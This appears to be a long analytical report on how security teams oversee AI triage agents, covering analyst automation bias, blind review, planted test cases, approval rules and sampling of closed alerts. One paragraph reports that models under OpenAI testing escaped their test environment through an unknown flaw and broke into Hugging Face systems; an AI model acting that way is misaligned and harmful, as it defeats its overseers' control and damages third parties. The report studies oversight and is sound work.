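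### How analysts handled the wrong verdicts

The table gives the share of emails that each group misjudged. The control group never saw the AI's verdicts.

| AI's verdict | Analyst's error | Informed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Calls it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Calls it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | Calls it malicious | 14% | 35% |
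| "Harmless", wrong | Calls it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences on "harmless" verdicts were statistically significant. The informed group also spent about 50% longer on each malicious email than the control group, so Bono seems right that these analysts weren't rubber-stamping the "malicious" verdicts.

Each analyst saw only one wrong "harmless" verdict, so the last row means that about 26 of the 56 informed analysts and 9 of the 52 in the control group missed theirs. The verdict may not explain the whole difference. The informed group always saw this email after the flagged ones, when they may have been tired or no longer expecting an attack. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could have shown whether the order mattered, but Bono doesn't report how it did on the planted errors.

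Were the informed analysts worse at recognising malicious emails, or just slower to call one malicious? Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of malicious emails that analysts call malicious, F is the share of harmless emails that they call malicious, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

ability to tell them apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold for saying "malicious": c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

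On the emails the AI had called harmless, d′ was 1.34 for the control group and 1.18 for the informed group, a small drop. The threshold rose much more, from −0.28 to 0.49. So the AI's verdict mainly made analysts demand more evidence before contradicting it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift in a web experiment with 290 people. Showing a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence participants considered sufficient and changed which errors they made, but not their overall performance. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

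Some of the shift in Microsoft's trial was sensible, because the analysts knew that 95% of "harmless" verdicts were right. Of the 20 emails with that verdict, the average informed analyst classified about 17 correctly and the average control analyst about 13. An analyst who accepted every verdict without reading the emails would have got 19 right and missed the one attack among them.

### Should anyone review the "harmless" verdicts?

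In Bono's figures, informed analysts caught 54% of the planted misses. Without human review, all of the misses would have gone through. Bono nevertheless concludes that people need not review the agent's findings, because analysts mostly agree with them.

Whether the review is worth the time depends on the numbers. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, 100 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 100 emails, of which 20 are harmless, and clears 900, of which 20 are malicious. At the trial's error rates and speeds, a review of the 900 would go like this:

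| Review of the 900 cleared emails | Analyst hours | Malicious emails caught, of 20 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged, of 880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the AI's verdict shown | 27 | 11 | 123 |
| With the AI's verdict hidden | 36 | 17 | 308 |

(Bono labels the times per email as seconds, but they match the totals only as minutes.)

At $50 an hour, the 27 hours cost about $1,370. If each of the 123 false alarms takes another half-hour to clear up, the total is about $4,450, or $410 for each malicious email caught. If one missed phishing email in 100 led to a $50,000 incident, the average miss would cost $500 and the review would just pay for itself. At one in 1,000, the review would cost more than it saved. The lower rate is plausible for phishing because at least one recipient was suspicious enough to report the email, although colleagues may have received the same message.

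The estimate of 11 is probably too high. The planted misses were emails that the agent had classified correctly, and its real misses are likely to be harder to recognise. Reviewers may also be less attentive, because only about 2% of the cleared emails in this example are malicious, compared with 5% in the trial. However, a borrowed explanation might be more or less convincing than one the agent wrote for its own mistake, and we can't tell which from the trial.

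The review that Microsoft keeps looks less impressive on the same figures. Of the 100 flagged emails, analysts would correctly clear about 9 of the 20 harmless ones, but they would also dismiss about 10 of the 80 malicious ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the same problem in a simulation. When analysts who were right 90% of the time reviewed every alert instead of about an eighth of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Somebody has to look at a flagged email to respond to it, but teams should recognize that overruling a "malicious" verdict could let an attack through.

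The best support for Bono's position comes from a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of an AI that estimated the probability. They gave too much weight to their own opinions. When the AI was confident, they also put in less effort and were less accurate than if they had followed its prediction. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases had almost no benefit.

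That result requires calibrated probabilities, which language models often lack. The experiment also counted every error equally, although a missed attack harms a SOC far more than an unnecessary review does. Skipping review of cleared emails is therefore defensible where a missed attack would do little harm and the team still checks a random sample, but the trial is a poor reason to extend the policy to, say, alerts about administrator logins.

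### Are experts less prone to automation bias?

The pattern in Microsoft's trial is much older than language models. In an early experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students monitor gauges and a map in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to events but failed to report 6 of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still raised the number of correct responses overall, from 83.7 to 88.7.

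The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis, and says that its strength varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. One of its main examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error let more errors through. Analysts in many SOCs have the same incentive to let errors pass, because escalating an alert means writing up a case and closing it takes one click. Participants in the experiment who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors.

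Most participants in such experiments have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those that found it mostly used crowd workers or gave experts a task outside their job. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. This is encouraging for SOCs, but the thirteen studies differed in many other ways, so they can't establish that expertise made the difference.

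Some experiments with doctors point the other way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones did worse, falling from 79.7% to 19.8%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites another study in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Like these doctors, Microsoft's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, although 109 of the 167 had no more than three years' experience.

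*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, received advice, and could then change their answer. When an AI gave wrong advice, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets' training in AI and military decisions may explain the gap, but the researchers can't be sure, because they didn't assign anyone to training and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

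The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of the trials analysed. Training that makes analysts more suspicious of an AI may therefore not help them recognise when it is right.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Analysts who must record their own verdict before seeing the AI's can't just adopt the AI's. According to research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), measures like this reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. But in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence risk, three measures meant to force people to think for themselves failed.

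Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may then defend a mistaken first view. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns of this, and also that mandatory checks can become a formality. The aircraft experiment is consistent with the first warning, because everyone answered before seeing the advice and many then rejected correct advice. However, it had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Overruling an AI is often a mistake. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to add an error as to remove one.

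An analyst needs about half an hour to investigate an alert properly and reach a verdict before seeing the AI's answer. Analysts who have only a minute will probably click "harmless" and move on to the AI's answer, and the team will record independent judgements that nobody made. It makes more sense to reserve the method for alerts where a miss would be very damaging.

### Blind second review

In a blind review, a second analyst examines the same evidence without seeing the first analyst's verdict. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center uses this method for firearms evidence. Normally, a second examiner can read the first one's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides them, and a manager reviews the results before the two examiners discuss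 them.

A SOC could do the same with an AI as the first examiner. The analyst should receive the original alert and access to the raw data, but not the agent's report. The records the agent retrieved are not enough on their own, because they may leave out the attack.

As a rough guide, the control group in Microsoft's trial missed only 17% of the malicious emails that the AI had supposedly cleared, but it also called 35% of the harmless ones malicious. Most disagreements between a blind reviewer and the AI will therefore be false alarms. Blind review may also help analysts keep their skills, since those who always start from an AI's report could lose the ability to work without one. The AI safety report cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI.

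### Accountability

Making a named person responsible for each closure is easy, which may be why it is popular, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported a benefit among people who felt accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told professional pilots in a flight simulator that they would be accountable, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, though perhaps only because careful pilots tend to feel that way.

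*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea on people choosing job applicants with an AI's help. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, showing them separate ratings instead of a single overall score helped, but reminding them that they were responsible for the decision didn't. Financial incentives don't reliably help either. Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from bonuses for accuracy, and Microsoft's informed analysts missed 46% of the planted attacks even though each was worth four times as much as a harmless email.

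An analyst who must approve 200 closures in a shift can't investigate them all, however responsible they feel, so putting the analyst's name on each closure mostly determines who gets blamed for mistakes.

### Planted test cases

A team can test how well its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by planting known AI errors in the output they review. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls this a reliance drill. Reviewers who accept the faulty output get an explanation afterwards. If many reviewers accept it, the organisation can add further checks or stop using the AI for that task.

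The Houston laboratory has shown that planted tests can work for years alongside real cases. A separate quality team prepares evidence with a known answer, invents a suspect, gets a real case number from the police system and submits everything through the normal channels. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 such cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Secrecy matters because people work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones. Microsoft's analysts knew they were in a study, so they may have been more careful than on an ordinary shift.

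Bono's method of planting errors would suit a SOC. The team takes an attack it has already handled, reverses the AI's verdict and borrows an explanation from a similar harmless alert. It also has to put the surrounding log records in the SIEM, or an analyst who runs the right search will find nothing and reasonably close the alert. Someone who knows about the test must be ready to step in before an analyst disconnects a working server.

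Small tests give only rough estimates. If reviewers miss 9 of 20 planted attacks, the 95% interval for their true miss rate runs from about 23% to 68%. That is enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to compare two analysts or to tell whether last month's training helped. Using the results to rank individuals would be unfair and could make staff anxious about being tricked. The paper on reliance drills treats this anxiety as a serious risk and recommends holding a debriefing after every drill and monitoring morale.

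## Which decisions need a person, and what should that person see?

A SOC doesn't have enough analysts to check everything an AI does, so it has to choose which decisions a person will make. The clearest cases are actions that are hard to undo and would do serious harm if they were wrong, such as stopping a production server, and national security agencies recommend human approval for these. They say much less about closing alerts, although a wrong closure is one of the hardest mistakes to notice. Whoever makes a decision should see the evidence itself as well as the AI's account of it.

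### What analysts kept from the AI's reports

The fourteen-month university study has the most detailed record of what analysts do with an agent's work. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's drafts with the reports analysts eventually filed for 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts handled the tickets, and three of them accounted for 100.

| Part of the draft | Tickets in which the analyst kept it | Share |
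|---|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommended action | 74 | 69% |

In the other 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action and filed a report calling for none. They still kept most of the investigation. The median similarity between draft and final report was 94.2% in these tickets, compared with 97.2% where analysts kept the recommendation. A report written from scratch scored about 50% on the same scale.

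Analysts accept these parts separately because each takes different knowledge to judge. They can check in a log whether a laptop contacted an address at 14:03. To decide whether that was an attack, they also need to know what is normal in the organisation. Whether to disconnect the laptop depends on what harm that would do and what colleagues have already done. In two tickets, the analyst agreed that the activity was malicious but deleted the recommendation because the user's account had already been disabled or the traffic blocked.

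The verdict figure overstates the disagreement between the agent and the analysts. Their verdicts differed in 36 tickets, but in 29 of those either the agent or the analyst was uncertain. They contradicted each other in only seven. Analysts also rewrote the text most heavily in those seven, where the median similarity was 67.9%.

A high rate of reuse doesn't establish that the agent was accurate. Median similarity was 69.8% under the agent's original instructions, 94.2% under a revision that changed only the report's layout, and 98.2% when analysts wrote their own instructions. The groups contained different tickets, so layout may not explain the whole gap, but the revision didn't improve the investigation itself.

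Nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so the 67% measures agreement, not how often the agent was right. Use was voluntary, so analysts may have picked tickets they expected the agent to handle well. Only experienced analysts had access, and the researchers had built the system they were studying. Banstola and colleagues take the edits as a sign that analysts didn't trust the agent blindly. But in 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the agent no message after the opening request, and one said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That degree of reliance is a reason for caution, since Microsoft's trial found that analysts miss more attacks after seeing a "harmless" verdict.

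### Showing the source page

At first, the agent described its lookups in words, such as "the reputation service had no bad reports about this address." The descriptions were correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks.

The researchers then changed the tools but not the model. Whenever the agent looked something up, a program also opened the matching web page and saved a screenshot for the report. The model could produce only text, so it could not have made up the screenshot. Analysts already put such screenshots in their own reports, so the new drafts also looked the way their colleagues expected.

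Between 28 May, when the first screenshots appeared, and the end of July, analysts used the agent on 105 tickets and kept at least some of its screenshots in 95. In the last four weeks of usage data, the agent worked on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. Median similarity rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but the earlier figure comes from only three tickets. Analysts may also have used the agent more because they got used to it or because of the revised layout, which arrived in July. The screenshots probably helped, given what the analysts had objected to, but the study can't establish by how much.

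Speed matters because an analyst who has to redo the work to check it saves no time. The three most frequent users estimated that the agent saved them 30% to 50% of the time per ticket, and the recorded times are consistent with that for two of them. The third estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, but took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent. The recorded times include interruptions.

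A screenshot is good evidence of what a page displayed when the program opened it, but the agent may have looked up the wrong thing. In the ticket about malware that was never on the computer, a screenshot of the file's scan results would have been genuine. Screenshots also don't show which searches the agent failed to run. Analysts added at least one image of their own in 51 tickets, so they often wanted evidence that the agent had not captured.

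Images of empty results can be especially useful if they include the search itself. One analyst saw from such an image that the agent's search had found nothing because it covered only one type of log. The sentence "no related activity found" would not have shown that mistake.

### What happened to the agent's doubts

In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as harmless. Fifteen of those were the alerts about network tunnels, which the analysts knew were common among students. That was a good reason to overrule the agent. But if one of those tunnels later turns out to belong to an intruder, an investigator reading the ticket without the agent's doubts may not realize that the analyst relied on an assumption about students.

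Writing "student's own device, tunnels are common here" would take one more line. A team could then find every alert closed on the same assumption. The team could also give the agent that knowledge for future alerts, but a broad rule such as "tunnels are normal" would help an intruder who used a tunnel. The rule should cover only certain devices and expire unless somebody renews it.

An agent can also be uncertain because its tools failed. In 12 tickets, analysts had to supply the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand because the agent's searches had returned nothing. An analyst who sees only the word "uncertain" can't tell whether to find a missing record or apply local knowledge. The agent would be more useful if it named the fact that would settle the question, such as whether the device belongs to a student.

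### Which explanations help analysts decide?

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared several ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

- a bar showing the AI's confidence
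- a written reason of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation, such as the address not being on a list of known threats
- a combination, with a confidence bar and further explanation that the participant could open

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Mental workload, 0–100 | Changed first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
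| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Combination | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

The counterfactual and the combination both led to significantly more correct decisions than the confidence bar or the written reason alone, but did not differ significantly from each other. The combination took less than a second longer than the confidence bar, though participants found it more demanding. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. 42% of participants said they glanced at the confidence bar but rarely looked at the details.

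Participants made only 96 decisions with each style, and they spent about 20 seconds on alerts that might take half an hour in a real SOC. The experiment had no group without explanations. The results also don't separate correct recommendations from wrong ones, so they don't show which style best helps analysts catch the AI's mistakes. Participants reported the most trust in the combination, but more trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

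Still, asking an agent what would change its verdict takes little effort, and a team can test the answer. The recommendations in the experiment came from a fixed template, so the software could show how changing an input would affect them. A language model's statement about its own verdict may be wrong, so a program should search for the evidence mentioned in that statement before anyone closes the alert.

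### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Each action an agent might take carries a different risk. Isolating a laptop, for example, means cutting it off from the network except for the security team's own connection. The last column of this table is one reasonable way to divide authority:

| Action | Harm if the AI is wrong | How easily people can put it right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
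| Search the logs | Wasted time, or private data sent to an outside service | There is usually nothing to undo | The agent, with read-only access |
| Close an alert | An attack continues | Reopening is easy, but nobody may know they need to | The agent for types of alert it has handled well in tests, otherwise a person |
| Isolate a laptop | One employee can't work | Reconnecting takes minutes, and the employee will complain | The agent, within limits that a person has set in advance |
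| Disable an account | One employee can't log in, or software that uses the account stops | Quick for an employee, slower if software has failed | The agent for ordinary staff accounts, a person for administrators' and software accounts |
| Stop a production server | Customers lose a service, and evidence in the server's memory may disappear | Restarting can take hours and may not recover lost data | A person |

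Reversibility depends on whether anyone notices the mistake as well as on whether the software can undo the action. The owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will call the help desk, but nobody will complain about a wrongly closed alert. A rule based only on changes to systems would therefore class closing an alert as one of the safest actions, even though its mistakes may last the longest.

The same action can also belong in different rows depending on the system. Isolating a receptionist's laptop is a nuisance, but isolating one that controls a hospital scanner could delay treatment. The team therefore needs an accurate list of its important systems before it gives an agent any power to act.

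### What official guidance and products ask for

The most detailed advice on approvals is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. They recommend that organisations classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, along with others where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Any request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

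The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes ones as well. Approval by several agents offers little protection if they all rely on the same incomplete evidence.

The same document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of the work in a SOC, where agents handle private data and can miss attacks. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), also published in May, describes AI triage with approval and a scenario in which a SOC gradually gains confidence in a system's ability to suppress false positives.

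This second document limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible, but also calls for human approval of any "state-changing" action. Isolating a laptop is reversible but changes its state, so the two rules conflict unless approval in advance counts as human approval. That reading seems sensible because the document also supports running response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

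NIST, the US standards body, is less specific. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) describe AI that triages incidents and recommends ways to contain them, with people reviewing the incident reports. They call for human review when AI analyses possible attacks, but don't specify which alerts a person should review. They list automated lockdown as an opportunity without saying which systems it should cover. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the draft also recommends deciding in advance when to switch off an AI's autonomy during a response. NIST still listed the profile as a draft in August 2026, on its page for the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder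 (2026).

These documents are advisory, and some current systems have weaker safeguards for closing alerts than for other actions. In Microsoft's Perception platform, people approve critical actions, but Microsoft's phishing agent and Databricks' triage agents can close alerts by themselves.

Requiring a person to approve every closure would not solve this. Only 2% of organisations in Dropzone's survey said they fully investigate every alert, Kelly reports, so analysts would have little time for each approval. A team will probably do better by reserving certain closures for people, such as those involving administrators' accounts or payroll systems, and having them investigate each one properly.

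### What an approval request should contain

Suppose an agent wants to disable an employee's account after two suspicious logins. A useful request might look like this invented example:

| Item | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Disable one payroll employee's account in every system |
| Evidence for it | Two login records, from Leeds and Singapore, four minutes apart, with links to the originals |
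| Evidence against it | Both logins passed the second identity check |
| Searches | No new mail-forwarding rules in the past 24 hours; remote-access log unavailable since 02:00 |
| What would change the verdict | A record that one login came through the company's remote-access service |
| Effect and reversal | The employee can't work; restoring access takes about five minutes |

The analyst can see that the log most likely to contain an innocent explanation is missing. A request that read "Impossible travel detected, 95% confidence, approve?" would have left that out.

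Ordinary software should fill in the action, the records and the status of each search. If the agent wrote those fields itself, it could describe one account while asking to disable another, and text planted by an attacker could influence what the analyst reads. The agent can still write the interpretation, clearly marked as its own.

The software must also enforce the decision. Telling the agent to ask first is weak protection if it already has the password to act. The agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions and a fresh permission check for every request. An approval to disable one account should therefore expire soon and not work for any other account.

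A recent incident shows why the limits need to be technical. While OpenAI was testing models with some safeguards deliberately turned off, the models escaped the test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to expand agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. The models had been given a hacking task rather than a SOC to defend, but a defensive agent with broad permissions could also take unintended actions.

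### When waiting for a person takes too long

Waiting for human approval can give an attacker time to spread. If an intruder can move from a laptop to a file server in five minutes, an approval that takes thirty minutes will come too late to stop that move. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, reports that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks and that agents can now carry out several stages with little human input. Megas and colleagues write that defenders will need to respond more quickly.

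We can estimate when acting at once is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, W the extra damage from waiting if it is, and C the cost of the action if it isn't. Assuming that a reviewer would make the right decision, acting at once is better if

p × W > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + W)

With some invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Extra damage from waiting (W) | Act at once if p is above |
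|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $100 | $10,000 | 1% |
| Disable a staff account | $200 | $10,000 | 2% |
| Stop an online shop's server | $100,000 | $50,000 | 67% |

The low threshold for laptops strongly supports automatic isolation, but only where waiting is that expensive. In the first section, 8.7% of the alerts the imaginary agent escalated were attacks, well above the 1% threshold. If the agent isolated a laptop for each escalation, an organisation with 3,000 alerts a day would wrongly disconnect about 150 laptops daily. Most of the organisation's real attacks would not spread within half an hour, so waiting would cost much less than $10,000, and the threshold rises towards 100% as that cost, W, approaches zero. Automatic isolation makes more sense for a short list of fast attacks, such as a program encrypting hundreds of files a minute.

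Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. An intruder who can trigger false alarms could make the agent lock out the administrators who would otherwise stop the attack. The team can reduce this risk by capping the number of automatic actions per hour, excluding critical systems and alerting an analyst as soon as the agent acts. Reconnecting a laptop automatically after a set time is riskier, because the attacker may still control it.

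Requiring approval for everything can lead to "oversight fatigue", which the Australian Signals Directorate lists among the risks of using AI in cyber defence. Approving narrow, reversible actions in advance leaves people more time for decisions about servers and administrators' accounts.

The fastest response may come from a fixed rule rather than a language model. A rule can isolate a laptop within seconds of detecting mass encryption, while Google's triage agent takes about a minute for an average investigation. The agent can then investigate while the laptop is offline, and an analyst can decide whether to reconnect it.

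## How can a team measure what its checks let through?

A team can estimate how often its AI wrongly closes alerts by having people reinvestigate a random sample of the closed ones. Missed attacks are rare, so finding none in a small sample is weak evidence, and setting a useful upper limit on the miss rate takes thousands of reviews. Sampling closed alerts can't find attacks that never raised an alert, so a team also needs to run known attacks through its systems.

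### Misleading accuracy figures

When attacks are rare, a high share of correct closures is weak evidence that a system catches them, as the base-rate example in the first section showed. Even the best of the five simpler arrangements in ALERT-BENCH wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. At a base rate of 0.5%, 99.8% of its closures would still be correct, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that number. Tsegai and colleagues therefore report the miss rate as well as the share of correct closures, and a buyer should ask for both.

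A perfect score can come from a very small test. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a triage agent that made no mistakes on six invented alerts. A simple set of rules had a recall of 0.75 on the same alerts, so four of the six must have been attacks, and the rules missed one. When an agent catches four attacks out of four, the 95% lower limit on its recall is 47%, so it could still miss about half of all attacks.

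Agreement with analysts can also overstate accuracy. Elastic counts an agent's verdict as correct when it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case. It reports that correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92%, without a change of model, after the team gave the agents each detection rule's investigation guide, details about the user, and analysts' reasons for closing earlier cases. But analysts see the agent's summary first and can close the case with a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed far more attacks than those who didn't, so Elastic's 92% probably includes some cases where the agent and the analyst were both wrong. The earlier 60% is less affected because analysts had stopped reading the summaries.

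Elastic's agents also treat past closures as correct. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, an agent may later use it as evidence that similar alerts are harmless. Agreement would then rise while the mistake continued.

### Sampling closed alerts

Suppose an agent closed 10,000 alerts last month. Analysts reinvestigate a random 300 without seeing its verdicts and find no attacks. The formula given earlier for testing a confidence threshold, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also gives the 95% upper limit here. Except in very small samples, that is roughly 3 ÷ n:

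| Reviews, with no misses found | Upper limit on wrong closures | Possible misses per 10,000 closures | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 | 500 |
| 5,990 | 0.05% | 5 | 2,995 |

If a team reviews 300 of 10,000 closed alerts and finds no missed attacks, the 10,000 could still contain about 100. If the agent correctly escalated 50 attacks that month, it might have missed two-thirds of all attacks. An agent that closed 10,000 alerts without reading them would have a 22% chance of passing the same review if 50 of those alerts were attacks.

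The 5,990 reviews in the last row put an upper bound on the agent's long-run error rate. A team needs fewer clean reviews, about 3,900, to show that a single batch of 10,000 closures contains no more than five misses, because those reviews cover a large share of the batch.

Small daily samples add up over time if the system being checked stays the same. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe reviewing 20 of about 500 alerts a day at Expel, a company that monitors its customers' security. A team that reviewed 20 alerts a day and found no errors would have 6,000 clean reviews after 300 days, but few SOCs go that long without changing their models, prompts or detection rules.

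The number of reviews matters much more than the percentage. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that analysts at Intezer, which sells AI for SOCs, recheck a random 5% of all processed alerts. At a SOC with 2,000 closed alerts, 5% is 100 reviews, and finding no errors only puts an upper limit of 3% on the error rate. With 200,000 closed alerts, 5% is 10,000 reviews, and the limit drops to 0.03%.

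These limits also hold only if reviewers recognise every attack in the sample. If they recognise 80%, a limit of 1% becomes 1.25%. Reviewers also raise false alarms, so a second person should check each apparent miss before the team counts it.

Some companies sample cases for review using ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods. Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes how the Swiss security company InfoGuard applies it. Each week, software picks random cases, with more from critical groups, and reviewers work through a mandatory checklist. They sort errors into three classes, with the strictest limit on those that could cause real harm, such as a missed serious incident. Samples grow when too many batches fail and shrink when quality stays high. Dropzone AI uses the same standard to check its agent's investigations.

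Shrinking the samples is risky when errors are rare. If 0.1% of closures are misses, a team that samples 50 closures a week has a 61% chance of finding no misses in ten weeks. The team would then relax its checks while the agent was still missing attacks. Bortoluzzi publishes no error rates, so we can't tell how well the method works at InfoGuard.

An easier measure, which Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* recommends, is to count closed alerts that later turn out to belong to confirmed incidents. The count is only a minimum, because it leaves out undiscovered attacks.

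### Sampling risky groups more heavily

A team can find more misses with the same effort by reviewing more of the closures that are likely to be wrong. Closures made after a search found no records are good candidates. Across the five simpler arrangements in ALERT-BENCH, 18% of them were misses, compared with about 9% of other closures. Alerts about administrators' accounts and alerts on which models disagreed also deserve extra reviews.

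The team then has to weight the results, because the sample no longer resembles the whole. For each group, it multiplies the share of misses in the sample by the number of closures in the group, then adds the results:

estimated misses = Σ Nₕ × (mₕ ÷ nₕ)

Here Nₕ is the number of closures in group h, nₕ is the number reviewed, and mₕ is the number of misses found. In this invented example, the team reviews 300 closures from each of two groups:

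| Group | Closed | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 300 | 6 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 300 | 1 | 32 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 7 | 42 |

Without weighting, a team that found 7 misses in 600 reviews would estimate 117 misses in 10,000 closures, nearly three times the weighted estimate. A simple random sample of 600 would have included only about 30 risky closures, probably with at most one miss among them.

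The single miss in the ordinary group contributes three-quarters of the estimate, because each review there represents about 32 closures. That contribution is also very uncertain, with a 95% upper limit of about 150 misses for the ordinary group alone. Sampling risky groups more heavily is therefore a good way to find and correct mistakes, but the team still needs many ordinary reviews to set a useful upper limit on total misses. Every group should get some reviews, since a new kind of attack may turn up in a group the team considered safe.

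### Results from a working SOC

The best-documented figures come from Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for its customers. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes the company's system, a conventional classifier rather than a language model. It learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts they would be unlikely to investigate. Over six months, it reduced the number of alerts by 61%, with a reported miss rate of 1.36%.

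To measure this rate, Sophos sends analysts some of the alerts that the system would have closed. Each category of alert gets an equal share of the sample. The sampled alerts also provide new training data, so the classifier doesn't learn from its own closures.

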